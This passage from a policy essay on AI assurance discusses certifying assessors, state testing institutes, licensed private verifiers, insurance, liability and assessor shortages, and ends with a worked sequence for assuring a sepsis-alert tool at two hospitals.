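Holding the bank responsible for the risk doesn't help unless it is accountable to the people it refuses. In cases like this, a public authority should set the limit on acceptable harm, and the deployer should have to show that it stays within that limit. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal for licensing private regulators, suggests something similar for banking, where a government could set minimum levels of consumer access to credit.

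### Certifying people or accrediting firms

If outsiders are to review deployers' work, buyers need to be able to tell good reviewers from bad ones. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that there is currently "no way of telling externally" whether a company is equipped for the work.

The UK government's approach is to build an AI assurance profession. Its September 2025 roadmap estimated that 524 companies in the UK sold AI assurance and that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. BCS's *What is AI assurance* reports that 84 of them are specialised firms, which account for about £360 million of that total, and that the whole market employs 12,572 people. These figures use the government's broad definition of assurance, so the market for independent checks is smaller.

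The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. To get there, the market would have to grow about 30% a year for 11 years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) attributes nearly the same figure to the roadmap but gives the date as 2030, which would require growth of about 63% a year.

The roadmap describes three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying processes such as a method for bias audits, and accrediting firms. The UK government chose to start with individuals. It worried that certifying processes would be slow and expensive, as it has been in cybersecurity, where approval under one widely used scheme takes six months to a year on average. It also worried that certification might lock in methods that experts haven't yet agreed on.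 Accrediting firms seemed premature because their services vary so much that common requirements would be hard to write.

A personal certificate can't show whether a firm gives its staff enough time or lets them report bad news. An assessor needed only time and a reason, not a rare qualification, to compare PIP's gel purchases with its output of implants. Accrediting firms addresses this problem better because it can cover staffing, fees and conflicts of interest, but an accredited firm can still send a beginner. Brown would build accreditation first. High-stakes work probably requires both accredited firms and personal certificates.

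The government followed the roadmap in June 2026 with a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year, including a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information assessors need. By late September this work was under way, but the UK still had no professional body to set and uphold standards for AI assurance, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group and expects auditors to be the first to get a professional certificate.

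The consortium has a possible conflict of interest because one founding member, the standards body BSI, sells certification and will help define the skills assessors need. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, and the members also include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has criticised reliance on self-assessment.

The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund's main result so far is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, under a contract worth £10.5 million before tax (Find a Tender, 2026). The centre will research how to measure AI performance and help companies validate new assurance tools. This is useful groundwork because even a certified practitioner will get unreliable results from an unreliable test. The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of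 AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Accreditation has moved faster than the roadmap implied. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has finished its pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems and is taking further applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. BSI was the first to qualify. The training and certification company PECB (2026) says that on August 18, 2026, it became the first body UKAS has accredited to certify people who implement and audit these systems.

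A buyer in the UK can already look for an accredited certifier or a certified auditor, but both credentials cover only work on management systems. They don't show that the holder can judge a particular AI system, such as a sepsis alert on a transplant ward.

### State testers

A government institute doesn't depend on clients renewing their contracts, and it can pay for tests that no single customer would buy. Soder and Oueslati want European governments to build or expand such bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest examples, and in October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for its testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

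But the institute can't compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A legal right to test models would help, though a UK law might be hard to enforce against a US company whose government had asked it to wait.

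Governments also have interests of their own. The announcement of the £120 million also says that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Nothing suggests that this has affected any test, but a private assessor who accepted such a gift from a company it evaluated would have to disclose it and perhaps withdraw.

State testers are also unlikely to reach most deployments. The institute concentrates on security risks from the most advanced AI, so it wouldn't send anyone to Birchwood. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it could instead help private firms by maintaining Inspect, its free testing software, and by helping to write requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify the firms that met those requirements. This would be a better use of the institute's few hundred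 experts than inspecting wards, but the institute would need a wider mandate.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is a leading advocate of a different division of labour, in which governments set safety outcomes and licensed private experts verify whether companies achieve them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sets out an early version, in which a government licenses several private regulators, either businesses or nonprofits. Each company must choose one and pay for its services, but may switch to another. The government supervises the private regulators instead of the companies.

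Private regulators are attractive because they compete to find cheaper and better methods. A private regulator could replace a test in weeks, while a ministry may need years if the test is fixed in law.

US states have started to adopt the idea. California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The bill directs the state to set up a framework for qualifying and designating independent verification organisations (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Connecticut has authorised a pilot, and Virginia ordered a study, due by November 1, to consider whether licensing is feasible. In Congress, a discussion draft would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verifiers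 (DLA Piper, 2026). Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, campaigns for this model.

The original proposal, in the 2020 paper, requires companies to choose a private regulator. Under Connecticut's law, companies instead "opt for the benefits" of verification, according to Hadfield, whom Fathom quotes. That option will attract careful companies, but it also lets reckless ones stay out.

The usual objection is that companies will capture their verifiers. If companies choose their verifier and can switch, verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were. Advocates reply that verifiers don't compete on how well they meet public goals, because the government sets those goals and can withdraw the licence of a verifier that fails to meet them. Whether that threat works depends on how likely the government is to notice a failure.

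For example, a verifier might have ten clients that each pay $500,000 a year. Failing one of them would lose it that client, leaving $4.5 million. Passing the client dishonestly would keep the whole $5 million unless the government found out and revoked the verifier's licence. Counting only one year's income, the verifier can expect to earn more by passing the client dishonestly whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the government would find out only through an accident that happens once in 50 years, the chance is about 2% a year. If the government thoroughly re-tests a random fifth of the results, the chance is at least 20%, and the verifier can expect to earn more by failing the client.

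Licensing therefore suits harms that a government can measure or re-test, such as false alarms, wrongly refused loans and unsafe driving. It suits catastrophic risks less well, because years without an accident prove little, and the government would need enough expertise to check the verifiers' reasoning. *Both eyes open* (2023) rightly treats the design of incentives for private regulators as a problem for governments, and models how regulators and AI companies respond to those incentives.

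### Insurers who price the risk

Insurers could put pressure on deployers without any new law. Insurers are already factoring assurance into decisions on cover, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). They also receive claims from many customers, so they may notice a rare fault that no single hospital could detect.

The insurance discount may be too small to pay for a good review, however. If a hospital without proper safeguards had a 2% yearly chance of a £200,000 claim, the expected cost to its insurer would be £4,000 a year. Safeguards that halved that chance would justify a discount of about £2,000 a year, which might buy a day or two of an outside reviewer's time. A hospital that commissioned a review only for the discount would buy the cheapest one its insurer accepted.

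Insurers also need past claims to set a price, and a new kind of AI agent has none. Until there are enough claims, insurers may exclude AI or rely on certificates whose value nobody has tested. Insurance works best as an extra incentive once others have worked out what a good assessment looks like. Insurers can't decide how many missed cases are acceptable, because that isn't only a question about money.

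### Who pays when an approved system does harm

Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved whether the evaluator, deployer or developer is liable when an AI system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Open-ended liability discourages careful firms from entering the field and leaves insurers with little basis for covering them. Brown wants specialised insurance for assessors, and Rumman Chowdhury has said that legal protection for independent evaluators would be among the most useful things a legislature could provide, though both run companies that would benefit.

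Complete protection from liability would remove one of the few penalties for careless work. A better rule would tie each party's liability to what it signed. The maker would be liable for the truth of its test results, the assurance firm for doing the checks it described, and the hospital for the decision to use the tool. A reviewer who did the work competently and stated its limits wouldn't be liable for a hazard outside those limits, but one who falsely claimed to have visited the ward at night would be liable for that claim.

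The deployer should also remain liable after the review. Otherwise hospitals would buy reviews to shift liability, and would have good reason to choose reviewers for their insurance rather than their judgement. European railway operators already remain responsible after a review.

### Too few assessors

There aren't enough competent outsiders to review everything. If a proper review of one tool in one hospital takes ten working days, reviewing Epic's second sepsis model at all 731 hospitals that use it would occupy about 33 people for a year. If each hospital had 20 such tools, reviewing them all would take about 665 people who understand both AI and hospital wards. Limiting reviews to the most dangerous tenth of tools would reduce that to about 66.

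Training more assessors will take time. Research for the UK roadmap found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing, and firms mostly train their own staff. Governments could require outside reviews for only a few uses at first and add more as the number of assessors grows. Requiring them for every use would probably lead to many quick reviews by people who had never worked in the setting where the system is used, such as a hospital ward.

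A more basic worry is that nobody has shown how well much of this work protects people. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) lists limited evidence that current assurance is effective among the UK public sector's problems. A government that pays for thousands of reviews should therefore record what each one changed. If the reviews almost never lead hospitals to change their plans, either those plans were already very good or the reviews are a waste of money.

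### A sequence for the two hospitals

A few bodies should divide the work on the sepsis tool so that each signs off only on what it can know.

| Step | Who does the work | Who signs, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| **Verify the product evidence** | The maker and an independent assurance firm | The maker signs its claims, and the firm signs a conclusion on them |
| **Assess the local use** | The hospital's safety lead, with ward staff | The safety lead signs the estimate of residual risk |
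| **Review the assessment, if the stakes are high** | An outsider who knows this kind of ward | The reviewer signs an opinion on the assessment |
| **Decide** | The hospital's board | The chief executive signs the acceptance of the risk and its conditions |
| **Check the conditions** | An internal auditor, or an assurance firm | The auditor signs a statement on whether the ward kept each condition |
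| **Restart when something changes** | The maker and the safety lead | The maker signs a notice of each update, and the safety lead signs the decision to continue, limit or stop |

Before anyone looks at the maker's file, each hospital should write a page on how it plans to use the tool, because otherwise it can't know what evidence to ask for. Birchwood would ask for results on transplant patients. If the file has none, the assurance firm can still confirm the other results, and Birchwood will know it has to find out for itself how the tool performs on those patients.

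The hospitals can share the check of the file. If it costs £60,000 and 200 hospitals use the result, each pays £300 instead of £60,000. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) also argues for reusable evidence, and argues that the decision to buy is a valuable checkpoint because most infrastructure organisations buy their AI instead of building it. A hospital should therefore finish its local assessment before it signs the contract, or keep the right to cancel.

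Ashdown could run the tool silently for eight weeks. It has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, so it would see about 154 in that time. If the tool flagged 80% of them, its true detection rate would probably lie between 73% and 86%. Birchwood would see only about 15 cases in the same eight weeks. If the tool flagged 12 of them, its true detection rate could be from 55% to 93%. Birchwood should instead run the tool on several years of stored records and use drills to find out how its nurses respond.

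The hospitals shouldn't decide for themselves whether they need an outside review, given how seldom railway companies chose one. A regulator could require one whenever a missed case might be fatal and the patients differ substantially from those in the maker's tests. Ashdown's patients resemble the tested ones, so its board could go ahead without a review. Birchwood would need one, and its reviewer should visit at night and ask what evidence supports the lower estimate of 17 missed cases a year. If there is none, Birchwood's board should base its decision on 30 missed cases a year, the most its own criterion allows.

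That leaves Birchwood no margin. Its plan assumed that staff on the long-stay wards would act on 90% of alarms. If they acted on only 85%, the worst-case number of missed cases would rise from 30 to about 34. The board should therefore make the 90% response rate a condition of use, along with an available nurse on every shift and an automatic warning when the laboratory link fails.

Checking those conditions is assurance again, because the criteria are now specific. The plan would produce about 156 alarms a year, so the auditor can read every record instead of sampling. They should compare the nurses' entries with something the nurses don't write, such as the times the laboratory received blood samples. The auditor can work for the hospital, as long as they don't report to the manager who bought the tool. At Birchwood, an outsider should repeat part of the check each year.

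How much of the sequence has to be repeated, and by which hospital, depends on what has changed. A new version of the model means that the product evidence must be reviewed again for both hospitals, and each must then repeat its local test. If Birchwood's laboratory changes its night hours, only Birchwood's assessment needs another review. If a nurse misses an alarm and the patient recovers anyway, the ward should report it, since the next patient may not recover. The UK government is considering how organisations should identify and report near misses involving AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Buckley would include AI incidents in existing incident-reporting systems, so nurses wouldn't have to fill in a separate form.

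Some changes are too gradual for anyone to notice, so the chief executive's approval should also expire, perhaps after a year. The safety lead would have to start the renewal a few months earlier, because switching the tool off on the expiry date could itself put patients at risk.
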